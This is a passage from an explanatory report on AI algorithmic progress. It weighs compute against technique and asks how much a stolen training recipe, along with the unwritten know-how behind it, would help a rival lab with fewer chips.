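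The graph may also exaggerate the change. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports concerns that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens partway through the series, and that the test sample is small. Progress on broader measures of capability did not speed up in the same way, according to a METR note described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

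### How both findings can hold

Mertens and colleagues credit compute with most of the progress at the frontier, while Kaplan credits algorithms. They describe different periods and kinds of model. The Mertens study's data end in March 2025, and it leaves out ten reasoning models because their developers do not reveal how much compute the models use while reasoning. Including those models lowers the estimated contribution of compute to frontier progress, though compute remains the largest factor.

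Frontier capability has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and the speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so most of its progress in that time must have come from later stages of training.

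*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. The two had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates that, among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a given pretraining loss still improves about half as fast as the open-weight frontier as a whole.

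The study's formula would miss much of the compute behind such gains, because it counts the text a model trained on but not the compute used in reinforcement learning. o3's gain came from a new technique and from the extra compute that the technique made worth using, but an analyst who entered o3 into the formula with GPT-4o's compute would credit the whole gain to technique.

Kaplan's "algorithmic progress" may also include better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and datasets of successive years and found larger gains from better data than from better model designs. Mertens and colleagues also include data quality in their efficiency terms, so taking Kaplan to mean only better equations would overstate the conflict between the two accounts.

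Errors in outsiders' estimates of compute could explain some of the remaining disagreement. The study estimates that GPT-4.5 used 10²⁷·⁶ FLOP, about 40 times the 10²⁶ that most 2026 Claude models stayed below. If the true figure were a tenth of that, compute's contribution in the table of improvements would fall from 2.9 to about 2.1, and GPT-4.5 would look much less inefficient. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without such estimates and still found that compute was the main driver at the frontier, but leaving them out also removed several of the largest closed models.

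### Technique and compute in recent gaps

Some newer evidence on differences between labs suggests that technique can matter a great deal. The start-up Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute, for roughly $0.5 million. The base version has only been through pretraining, so the result does not show that Magic can match DeepSeek's finished product. It does mean that a company with few chips can be far ahead of a larger one in pretraining technique.

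Compute alone does not easily explain why the lead has also passed from one lab to another. In late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist noted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that this put it in the lead. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled only in late 2025, after which it took the lead. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, about a year apart. Others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents that help with its research. If nostalgebraist is right, the gap lasted well after the basic idea had become public, since Anthropic had its own reasoning model by March 2025.

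Technique is itself partly a product of compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Under this formula, a lab with the same researchers as its rival but twice the compute for experiments improves its techniques about 37 percent faster. The regression would count the resulting advantage as a company effect, even though part of it came from the extra compute.

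## Whether the gains come from a few large ideas or many small ones

If a laboratory's advantage in technique comes mostly from one idea, a thief who learns that idea gets most of the advantage. If it comes from fifty small improvements, the thief needs nearly the whole recipe. When techniques with compute multipliers m₁, m₂ and so on together give a gain of M, one can measure each technique's share with logarithms:

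share of technique i = log mᵢ / log M.

Amodei's list of frequent 1.2x improvements, occasional 2x ones and rare 10x ones is consistent with gains coming mainly from a few large ideas or from many small ones, because he did not say how often the 10x improvements come. In January 2025 he guessed that the total gain, including more efficient use of hardware, was about 4x a year. Eight 1.2x improvements or two 2x improvements would produce that gain, while one 10x improvement would equal about 20 months of progress at that rate.

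### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated how fast pretraining techniques had improved since 2012. They collected test results for 231 language models and fitted the equation

L = (A / N^α) e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) e^(−b(Y − Y₀)).

L is the model's loss, N its number of parameters, D the number of tokens it trained on and Y its year of publication, counted from a reference year Y₀. A, B, α and β are constants. The rates a and b describe how quickly better techniques reduce the loss of a model of fixed size trained on a fixed amount of text.

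Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extending this trend from 2014 to 2023 implies a gain of about 22,000-fold. They called this a naive extrapolation, and they observed no gain even half that large in their data.

The equation is based on steady improvement, so it cannot show whether the improvement came from a few ideas or many. Ho and colleagues separately estimated the Transformer's contribution as a multiplier of 7.2 (95 percent range 3.3 to 45.7). By the formula above, that is about 20 percent of the total. Other improvements would have to supply the remaining 3,000-fold gain.

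### Testing one component at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for those improvements by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They mainly used ablation, which means changing one component of a system to see how much worse it performs. They replaced the components of a modern 3.6-million-parameter Transformer one at a time, usually with older alternatives, and adjusted the learning rate (the size of each training step) for each version. They compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

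| Newer component | What the component does | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each step instead of after it | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.87x |
| AdamW optimizer instead of SGD | Turns errors into adjustments of the weights | 1.67x |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding | Keeps track of word order | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Transforms the signal inside each layer | 1.17x |
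| Newer learning-rate schedule | Varies the size of the training steps over time | under 1.05x |

None of these changes doubles efficiency on its own, and together they achieve less than their separate multipliers suggest. The individual gains, including the step from the older LSTM network to the Transformer, multiply to 21.7, but Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 7.9 when they compared the complete modern system with the LSTM. They also compared the modern Transformer with a version that had four older components. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern one would be 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured figure was 1.33. A different way of reading the training curves gives 2.7 instead, so the size of this shortfall is uncertain.

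Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall with the analogy of putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine might perform worse there than in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it, and an observer would overestimate how much engines have improved. A developer that tests each change on top of its current recipe avoids this error, but the multiplier it measures may be higher or lower in a rival's recipe.

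Gundlach and colleagues then added estimates from other research for techniques they could not easily test: about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, 3-fold for better datasets and 1.6-fold for better ways of dividing text into tokens. With these included, the total came to about 76-fold, a factor of 290 below the estimate of 22,000.

### Gains that grow with compute

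Techniques whose benefits depend on scale could explain the difference. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running memory, whereas a Transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes, up to 20.5 million parameters for the LSTMs and 29 million for the Transformers. They subtracted 1.9 from each loss to exclude the error that no model can remove, since text is partly unpredictable. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to bring the remaining loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5.

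The fitted curves show why the advantage grows. The remaining loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.093) for the Transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM, where C is compute. Setting the two losses equal gives

multiplier ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28.

Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the advantage was about 77-fold at the amounts of compute developers used in 2017.

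Their other scale-dependent change is the Chinchilla rebalancing, a new way to divide compute between a larger model and more text. A 2020 paper by Kaplan and others had recommended putting most of any increase in compute into model size. With 100 times more compute, a developer following that advice would make the model about 29 times larger and use 3.5 times more text. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that both should grow about equally, which here means about tenfold each. The two rules give similar results at the scales tested in 2020 but diverge as compute increases.

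Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023:

| Change | Multiplier at 2023 compute | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7x | 16% |
| Other changes, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360x | 100% |

Two changes account for 88 percent of the reconstructed gain. The full reconstructed gain is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, other small techniques or errors in their own extrapolation could explain the difference.

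The extrapolation is the weakest part of the study. The experiments took three days on eight older chips, and the 2023 figure assumes about 100,000 times more compute than the larger LSTM runs used. If the difference between the two exponents is 25 percent larger or smaller than measured, the total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the curves fixed to the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The Transformer and the rebalancing still account for most of the gain across that range. Better-tuned LSTMs might also narrow the gap, since researchers have put far less effort into scaling them than Transformers. Nobody knows how many developers followed the 2020 advice, so the rebalancing may have contributed less in practice.

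The study may also underestimate another large idea, mixture-of-experts designs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites later research in which their advantage also grows with compute. The advantage is 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one paper and 20-fold at 10²⁰ in another. Using 7 instead of 2 in the table would raise the total to about 12,000-fold, much closer to 22,000, and three ideas would then account for about 97 percent of the total.

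### Large ideas that everyone has

These results are a good precedent for the view that AI leads rest on a few stealable secrets. The Chinchilla rule fits in one sentence, and the main idea of the Transformer fits in a few pages. If Google had kept the Transformer secret, its rivals might have needed dozens of times more compute to match it in 2017, and still more as models grew.

Google published the transformer and DeepMind published the Chinchilla rule. Every serious developer now uses both, so neither explains why one laboratory is ahead of another. The other published techniques that Gundlach and colleagues tested are small changes that partly overlap. Today's leads could rest on such changes, or on a large idea that its discoverer has kept secret. The study covers public techniques up to 2023, so it cannot rule out a secret idea.

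Findings by Gundlach and colleagues weaken Aschenbrenner's premise that a secretive laboratory could pull away from its rivals at the long-run rate of efficiency gains, about threefold a year. They show that a steady trend of this kind can appear even when nobody invents anything. If developers keep training the same mixture-of-experts Transformer design with more compute every year, its efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63 percent a year, while its efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer does not change. Much of the historical trend may therefore come from a published idea that yields larger gains as compute grows, and rivals with enough compute get those gains too.

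Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, now accepts much of this. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he writes that many of the gains researchers attributed to a stream of new algorithms may have come from scaling up a handful of them, and that others came from better data. But he doubts that scale dependence explains everything, partly because capabilities had kept improving over the previous year with little growth in training compute. He thinks better data is a more likely cause.

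Large ideas are also hard to recognize when their benefits depend on scale. Some may look unremarkable, or even harmful, in a small experiment and help only in a large one. The valuable secret may then be the result of the large experiment, since rivals could already know the idea and have dismissed it.

### How small improvements add up

The best public account of small improvements comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, an open competition to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight chips. METR (2026) classified all 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. These records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup, so the average record improved on the previous one by less than 5 percent.

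METR rated most of the changes shallow or moderate, such as adjusting a setting or switching to a newer software library. Together, these produced a speedup of about 21-fold, nearly 90 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. METR counted only one breakthrough, an optimizer called Muon, which the Chinese developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later used in much larger models.

The competition's rules partly explain why small changes dominate. Contestants start with a Transformer and cannot change the dataset or make the model much larger, which excludes the kinds of change that mattered most in Gundlach and colleagues' study. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach's analysis of the competition, finds no clearly scale-dependent technique among the records. It estimates that progress on models of this size has been about 1.6-fold a year since 2019. By the formula used earlier for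 Aschenbrenner's claim, a developer improving at that rate while its rivals stood still would need almost five years to build a tenfold advantage and almost ten for a hundredfold one.

Techniques that contestants took directly from published papers or software gave a 6.7-fold speedup, adaptations of existing work another 3.0-fold, and ideas invented for the competition only 1.6-fold. So most of the gain came from finding, combining and testing things that were already public. This supports the know-how view, although the finished product is a single training script that anyone can copy, however many small steps went into it.

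### Byrnes's five categories

The speedrun covers only one part of model development. Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) sorts all of it into five categories. Byrnes has never trained a language model, and his numbers are rough guesses.

- **The core learning algorithm** includes network designs and optimizers. Byrnes credits the Transformer with a very large gain, and everything else since 2018, apart from the Chinchilla correction, with probably less than tenfold, or about 30 percent a year.
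- **Long-context techniques** let a model work with much more text at once, for example by storing less information about each earlier token. Byrnes considers them very important but has no figure for them.
- **Optimizations** fit the training program to particular chips and a particular size of model.
- **Data improvements** include better filtering, material written by paid experts, and text generated by other models.
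- **New kinds of training and use** include reinforcement learning, step-by-step reasoning, images and tools. Byrnes thinks that a gain in efficiency does not describe them well.

Optimization constantly produces gains, but not lasting growth. Byrnes thinks optimizing a hasty first version of a training program could make it 20 times faster, and that engineers might still find another threefold speedup many months later. But a program cannot use more than 100 percent of a chip's capacity, and engineers must redo much of the work for each new generation of chips. A firm's optimizations may therefore be of little use to a rival with different hardware, and they soon become outdated.

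Byrnes suspects this category inflates Amodei's estimate of fourfold a year. Suppose a company uses 60 percent of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips and drops to 40 percent because the larger system is harder to coordinate. If its engineers get back to 60 percent, the company may record a multiplier of 1.5, though an outsider would see only more chips running at the old efficiency. Anyone who counts both the multiplier and the added compute counts part of the same gain twice. Amodei knows far more about training than Byrnes does, but he said his estimate included hardware and efficiency.

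A count of algorithms leaves out data, which is probably the larger omission. In Patel and Han's largest training runs (10¹⁹ FLOP), improvements in data between 2019 and 2025 gave a 12-fold gain, and improvements in model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were largely independent. They caution that careful filtering may help small models more than large ones, which can absorb more text of mixed quality. They also think many model improvements helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, a benefit that a compute multiplier measured on a small model does not capture.

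Some data techniques are simple to describe. For example, a lab can train a second program to predict which documents will improve a model, then keep only those. But doing this takes a large collection of text and many trial runs, and an employee who leaves with the idea would still lack the finished dataset.

Some gains have no identifiable idea behind them. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a commenter's reply to Byrnes, compares three families of models on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two families from 2023 while using roughly a tenth as much compute, even though it followed an older rule for dividing compute between model size and text. The commenter found almost nothing in the Gopher paper that would explain this. Better data or more careful engineering might explain it, and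 either would fit the view that leads rest on diffuse know-how. However, the comparison uses only one test, and DeepMind could have left an important technique out of its paper.

### Gains since 2024

The largest recent gain came from reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason step by step. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds a recent speedup on three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would, though reasoning models also cost much more to run. That would make it one of Amodei's rare large multipliers, and Forethought calls it probably the greatest single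 leap of the last few years.

Large ideas therefore did not end with the Transformer, but reinforcement learning depended heavily on earlier progress. It can strengthen only behavior that earns a reward, so a model that solves a task once in a million attempts provides almost no successes to learn from. If the model succeeds once in twenty attempts, a few hundred attempts provide plenty of examples. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) therefore describes the success of reinforcement learning as partly a breakthrough in data, because better data had made pretrained models good enough to succeed some of the time. A developer with the method but a weak pretrained model would have gained much less from it.

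The method was at first cheap for developers that had a strong model. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 on this stage of training was enough for huge gains. DeepSeek's R1 essentially reproduced OpenAI's work on o1, at a similar scale and with similar results. Amodei expected this period to be short because companies were already preparing to spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on the same stage. Progress would then depend increasingly on compute and on making the method work at a much larger scale.

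No one has measured how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute, the way Gundlach and colleagues did for the Transformer. Forethought thinks the gain probably depends on scale, since small models stop improving at a much lower level, but it finds no conclusive evidence. An experiment would be hard to design because reinforcement learning follows several other training stages, each of which affects the result.

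Estimates of the overall rate since 2023 are higher than older ones but do not break it down by idea. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates that the compute needed to match an earlier model falls 16- to 60-fold a year, including gains from later training. Ho's best guess is about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. If tenfold is right, improvements at the speedrun's pace of 1.6-fold would account for only about a fifth of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Data, reinforcement learning and the growing benefit from older ideas would have to account for most of the rest.

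In pretraining, small improvements may still add up to a large advantage. Magic attributes its efficient recipe to gains that compounded over time. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen faster since February 2026, but the company has not explained publicly how much of this came from a single discovery.

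## What a stolen technique is worth to a rival with less compute

If a technique's multiplier grows with compute, a thief with fewer chips gains less from it than the developer that invented it. But the thief also avoids many of the experiments that went into finding it, and for a rival short of chips, this saving can be worth more than the technique itself.

### How much of the gap a theft closes

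Suppose a leader has r times as much compute as its rival. Both use the same techniques, except for one secret technique of the leader's that multiplies effective compute by m at the leader's scale. The leader then has r × m times as much effective compute as the rival. If the rival steals the technique and it multiplies the rival's effective compute by m′, that ratio falls to r × m / m′.

If a leader has ten times its rival's compute and a secret technique that makes compute three times as effective at any scale, it has 10 × 3 = 30 times its rival's effective compute. Once the rival steals the technique, both developers have it, and the gap falls to 10x, all of it due to compute.

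Now suppose that the technique is worth 10x at the leader's scale, but that its multiplier grows as compute to the power 0.25, slightly more slowly than Gundlach and colleagues estimated for the Transformer. With a tenth of the compute, the rival gets only

m′ = 10 × (1/10)^0.25 ≈ 5.6.

The theft cuts the gap from 100 to about 18.

In general, if the multiplier grows as compute to the power k, the gap after the theft is

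r × r^k = r^(1 + k),

provided that the technique helps the rival at all. The size of the multiplier drops out. Once both developers have the technique, only the compute ratio and the exponent matter, and a positive exponent makes a lead in compute count for more than it otherwise would.

The rival still gains more from the theft in the second example, because its effective compute rises 5.6-fold instead of threefold. A technique with a large benefit that works best at scale can therefore be more useful to steal than one with a small benefit at every scale. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, the pace used earlier, the theft in the first example saves the rival about five months and leaves it about 10 months behind. In the second example, it saves the rival about eight months and leaves it about 13 months behind.

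### Techniques that have to wait for chips

A much more pessimistic model for the thief appears in an appendix by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a study of whether AI systems could keep speeding up their own development. Researchers usually assume that

capability = A × T,

where A is the efficiency of the algorithms and T is training compute. As an extreme alternative, the appendix considers

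capability = min(A, T) × T,

where min(A, T) is whichever of the two is smaller. Better algorithms raise capability only as long as the developer has enough compute to make use of them. If compute stops growing, capability eventually stops at T², however good the algorithms become.

Suppose the leader has A = 10 and T = 10, for a capability of 100, while the rival has A = 1 and T = 1, for a capability of 1. If the rival steals the leader's algorithms, its A rises to 10, but its capability stays at min(10, 1) × 1 = 1. If it later triples its compute, raising T to 3, its capability rises to 9, compared with 3 without the theft. The theft helps only as the rival acquires more chips, and by then it may have found the technique itself.

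| How the technique depends on compute | Worth to leader | Worth to rival | Gap before theft | Gap after theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 3x | 3x | 30x | 10x |
| Multiplier grows as compute^0.25 | 10x | 5.6x | 100x | 18x |
| Extreme model | 10x | 1x | 100x | 100x |

Cunningham and colleagues do not present the extreme model as an estimate, and they warn against assuming that progress must favor large scale because it has in the past. The rapid growth in developers' compute may have led them to find techniques that work best at large scale. A developer with a fixed stock of chips would have little reason to look for such techniques and no way to check that they worked. It might instead learn to make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

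If a leader's secrets work best at the leader's own scale, a rival with few chips would gain little from stealing them. The rival's own research would also be better suited to the compute it has, so it would have less need to steal.

Some techniques do work at any scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) divides published techniques into "compute-independent" ones, such as rotary encoding and FlashAttention, a faster way of calculating attention, and "compute-dependent" ones, such as the Transformer and mixture-of-experts designs. It then tests a selection from each group by training small language models of two sizes. The compute-independent techniques together gave a multiplier of up to 3.5, close to the 3x in the first example. The compute-dependent ones made the smaller models worse and had roughly no net effect as the models grew. Both sizes were tiny by commercial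 standards, so the experiment supports the distinction but doesn't show whether a real rival would have enough compute to benefit from the second group.

### The gap and the level

The developer with the most compute can benefit from an efficiency gain even when everyone shares it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of falling training costs. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, which also helps the developer with the largest budget. A small developer can now build a model that only the leader could build before, but by then the leader has built a better one.

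Pilz and colleagues' basic model assumes that every developer gets every improvement. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since unpublished advances spread only through leaks, independent discovery and staff changing jobs. In their terms, a theft turns a private improvement into a shared one, but the leader keeps the advantage of its larger budget.

The leader's advantage can still disappear if performance has a ceiling. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and after that a leader could gain almost nothing from further efficiency, while its followers could catch up. But where competitors work directly against each other, as in securities trading, even a small advantage may be very valuable. Leaders have also tended to increase their spending faster than smaller developers, so the compute ratio may grow after a theft.

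How serious a theft is depends on whether the concern is how far the rival trails the leader or what the rival can now build. Suppose a dangerous capability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, requires effective compute of five times the rival's actual compute. In the first example, the theft raises the rival's effective compute from 1 to 3 times its actual compute, which is not enough. In the second, the theft raises it to 5.6 times and gives the rival the capability, even though the rival remains further behind the leader.

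### The cost of finding a technique

The discussion so far has counted only the compute a rival needs to use the technique. The leader also needed compute to find it, and the published record suggests that this often takes surprisingly little. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, it adds up the compute for the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it, where that paper gives enough detail.

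About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half would have been possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight older chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. Nine of the innovations needed almost no computation because they produced mathematically identical results faster and could be checked without a full training run. Some of these nine did need many chips at once. ZeRO, which spreads a model's training across many chips, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

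Barnett concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. If so, a rival could find many techniques by itself, and stealing them would save it little. But among techniques that needed significant computation to develop, the total computation required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, developing the typical technique of 2028 will take hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s.

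The count also leaves out much of the research a thief would most like to skip: failed experiments, later work to confirm that a technique still helps in a large model, and anything closed laboratories have kept to themselves.

### The cost of knowing what works

Companies' spending gives a better idea of the whole search. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much three developers spent on the runs that produced their released models and compares it with their total spending on R&D compute. The OpenAI figures come from an earlier Epoch AI estimate for 2024, and those for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai come from stock-market filings that cover a year from the second half of 2024.

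The last column of the table is 1 divided by the final runs' share. This is the largest factor by which a company could increase its final-run spending if it stopped all experiments.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Largest possible increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10x |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | 8x |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | 4x |

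The rest went on experiments at various scales, generating training text, basic research and models that the companies never released.

No thief could save all of this. A stolen recipe does not include the training text the victim generated, unless the thief steals that too. The thief also needs some experiments to adapt the recipe, and if it stopped all research, it would have nothing new for its next model. But even a partial saving could be large. Suppose the rival in the first example uses 10 percent of its research compute for final runs, and stolen results let it raise this to 50 percent. Its final run can then be five times larger, which shrinks the remaining gap from a factor of 10 to a factor of 2 and is a larger gain than the factor of 3 from the technique itself.

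How much computing a stolen technique saves a rival depends on what the thief takes. The idea alone may save little, because it may have taken little computing to find. The leader's records of what worked at scale and what failed could save the rival months of computing.

A rival can get some of the same information without stealing anything. Denain and Wu point out that ideas spread through publications and rumors, and that competitors can train on a leading model's outputs. Companies behind the frontier should therefore need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, though its share falls to about 12 percent without its video models. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Z.ai does not fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

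### DeepSeek-V3 as a test case

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the best-known model from a developer with limited access to chips. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained it on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million chip-hours, or less than two months. Training the model to handle longer text took another 119,000 chip-hours, and post-training took 5,000. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, all of this cost $5.576 million.

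DeepSeek said its $5.6 million figure excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. If the final run's share of research compute was similar to that at the three companies above, the whole effort would have cost between $25 million and $58 million in compute. This estimate is rough because the companies' shares cover several models over a year and DeepSeek's own share is unknown. A competent thief with the complete recipe and training data would have had to spend closer to $5.6 million.

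Some people doubted that the run cost so little, but the compute DeepSeek reported is consistent with known scaling laws. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to the model's size and design and predicted 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 2.5 million chip-hours, compared with the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported.

DeepSeek had still used its compute well. Sanderson and colleagues compare its V3 model with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million hours to train on H100 chips and performed about as well or worse. On that comparison, better technique let DeepSeek match or beat Llama with one-eleventh of the chip time. The size of the advantage in technique is uncertain because the two models used different chips and training data. Llama was also easy to beat on efficiency, and the regression by Mertens and colleagues did not rank DeepSeek especially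 high among major developers.

DeepSeek's V3 uses a mixture-of-experts design, which Sanderson and colleagues class as compute-dependent, with its greatest benefits in models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek had far fewer chips than the American leaders, but its training run was almost 30 times larger than that threshold. A rival can have much less compute than the leader and still have enough to benefit from a technique that helps only at scale. This case is a poor fit for the extreme model, in which a stolen technique does nothing for a rival with a tenth of the compute.

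V3 is not a case of theft, however. Barnett traced 17 of its innovations and found that DeepSeek had developed five, a share that may be too high because developers tend to cite their own work. Most of the others came from public papers. V3 shows how far a capable developer can get with modest compute and good techniques, but not whether it could have done the same with stolen ones.

### China's compute in late 2026

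How many chips a Chinese thief would have depends on what one counts. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, and estimated that it has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That is a ratio of about 14 to 1 in favor of Colossus 2, and they expect the Chinese site to remain far behind until at least 2028. Stealing the scale-dependent technique from the second example would cut the gap between developers using these two sites from a factor of 143 to about 28.

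Chip production is even more unequal. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei's total output of computing power is about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

Chinese companies also narrow the gap by renting chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this rented cloud capacity at the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Horinger site at the equivalent of only about 81,000. The rented capacity is spread over many companies and locations, so no single developer could use all of it for one training run.

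The Horinger site alone has a lot of compute relative to what a stolen recipe might require. On paper, it could repeat the V3 run in about a day and a half. If its chips ran at 15 to 35 percent of their peak speed, the range Denain and Wu assume for pretraining, the site could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in six weeks to three months. Most of the 2026 Claude models used less compute than that. If the run took up the same share of research compute as at OpenAI in 2024, developing the recipe from scratch would take the site about 14 to 33 months.

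The shortage of chips is therefore a much greater obstacle to finding a frontier recipe than to using one for a single training run. The shortage would also limit how many users a Chinese developer could serve with the finished model. The estimate of six weeks to three months assumes that the recipe would run about as well on Huawei's chips as on Nvidia's, and the thief's engineers would have to adapt it to achieve that.

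## Practical skill that a written technique leaves out

A competent reader can follow a correct recipe and still fail, because its writer leaves out whatever seems too obvious to mention and may not be able to put some of the skill into words. In the 1950s the chemist Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and he later observed that "we can know more than we can tell".

Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers about the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, but Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that other laboratories often could not build one without help from one of Lawrence's students. The physicist Merle Tuve brought a Berkeley graduate to Washington to make sure that his own cyclotron would work.

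Small omissions can add up to a large obstacle. Suppose a recipe leaves 20 choices unstated, any wrong choice spoils the result, and a good engineer guesses each one correctly 95 percent of the time. The chance of getting all 20 right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. An engineer who gets a bad result must then work out which guess was wrong, without help from the recipe. The inventor has already done that search and may have forgotten that these were choices at all.

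### Three kinds of unwritten knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins began by studying how scientists learned to build a new type of laser in the early 1970s. It seemed to him more like learning a language than collecting separate pieces of information. He later concluded that he had been mixing up three kinds of knowledge, which Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, distinguishes as follows:

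- **Relational** tacit knowledge is unwritten for no deep reason. Its owner may be keeping it secret, or may not realize that somebody else needs it. People can write it down, at least a bit at a time.
- **Somatic** tacit knowledge is held in the body, like the ability to ride a bicycle. The rider can't explain it, but a scientist could in principle.
- **Collective** tacit knowledge belongs to a group. Machines can do much of a master baker's work, but deciding how much a loaf may vary and still be acceptable depends on standards that people share. Collins sees no way, at present, to make such knowledge explicit.

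The three usually occur together, and a learner can't easily tell them apart because each seems to require contact with someone who already has it.

Software work involves almost no somatic knowledge. Much of what an AI laboratory leaves unwritten is probably relational, such as the reason for an odd setting or the result of an experiment that nobody wrote up. Some is collective, such as a team's sense of what makes a good answer or a promising result. The ability to recognize trouble in a training curve is harder to classify. It comes from practice, like riding a bicycle. An engineer may have it without being able to state the rule behind it, though someone else might work out that rule.

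Collins's definition of tacit knowledge includes well-kept secrets, which a thief can take. A laboratory that relies heavily on unwritten knowledge may therefore still be vulnerable to theft. Its safety depends on how much of that knowledge is relational and how much has left traces in files and messages.

### Judgment in nuclear weapons design

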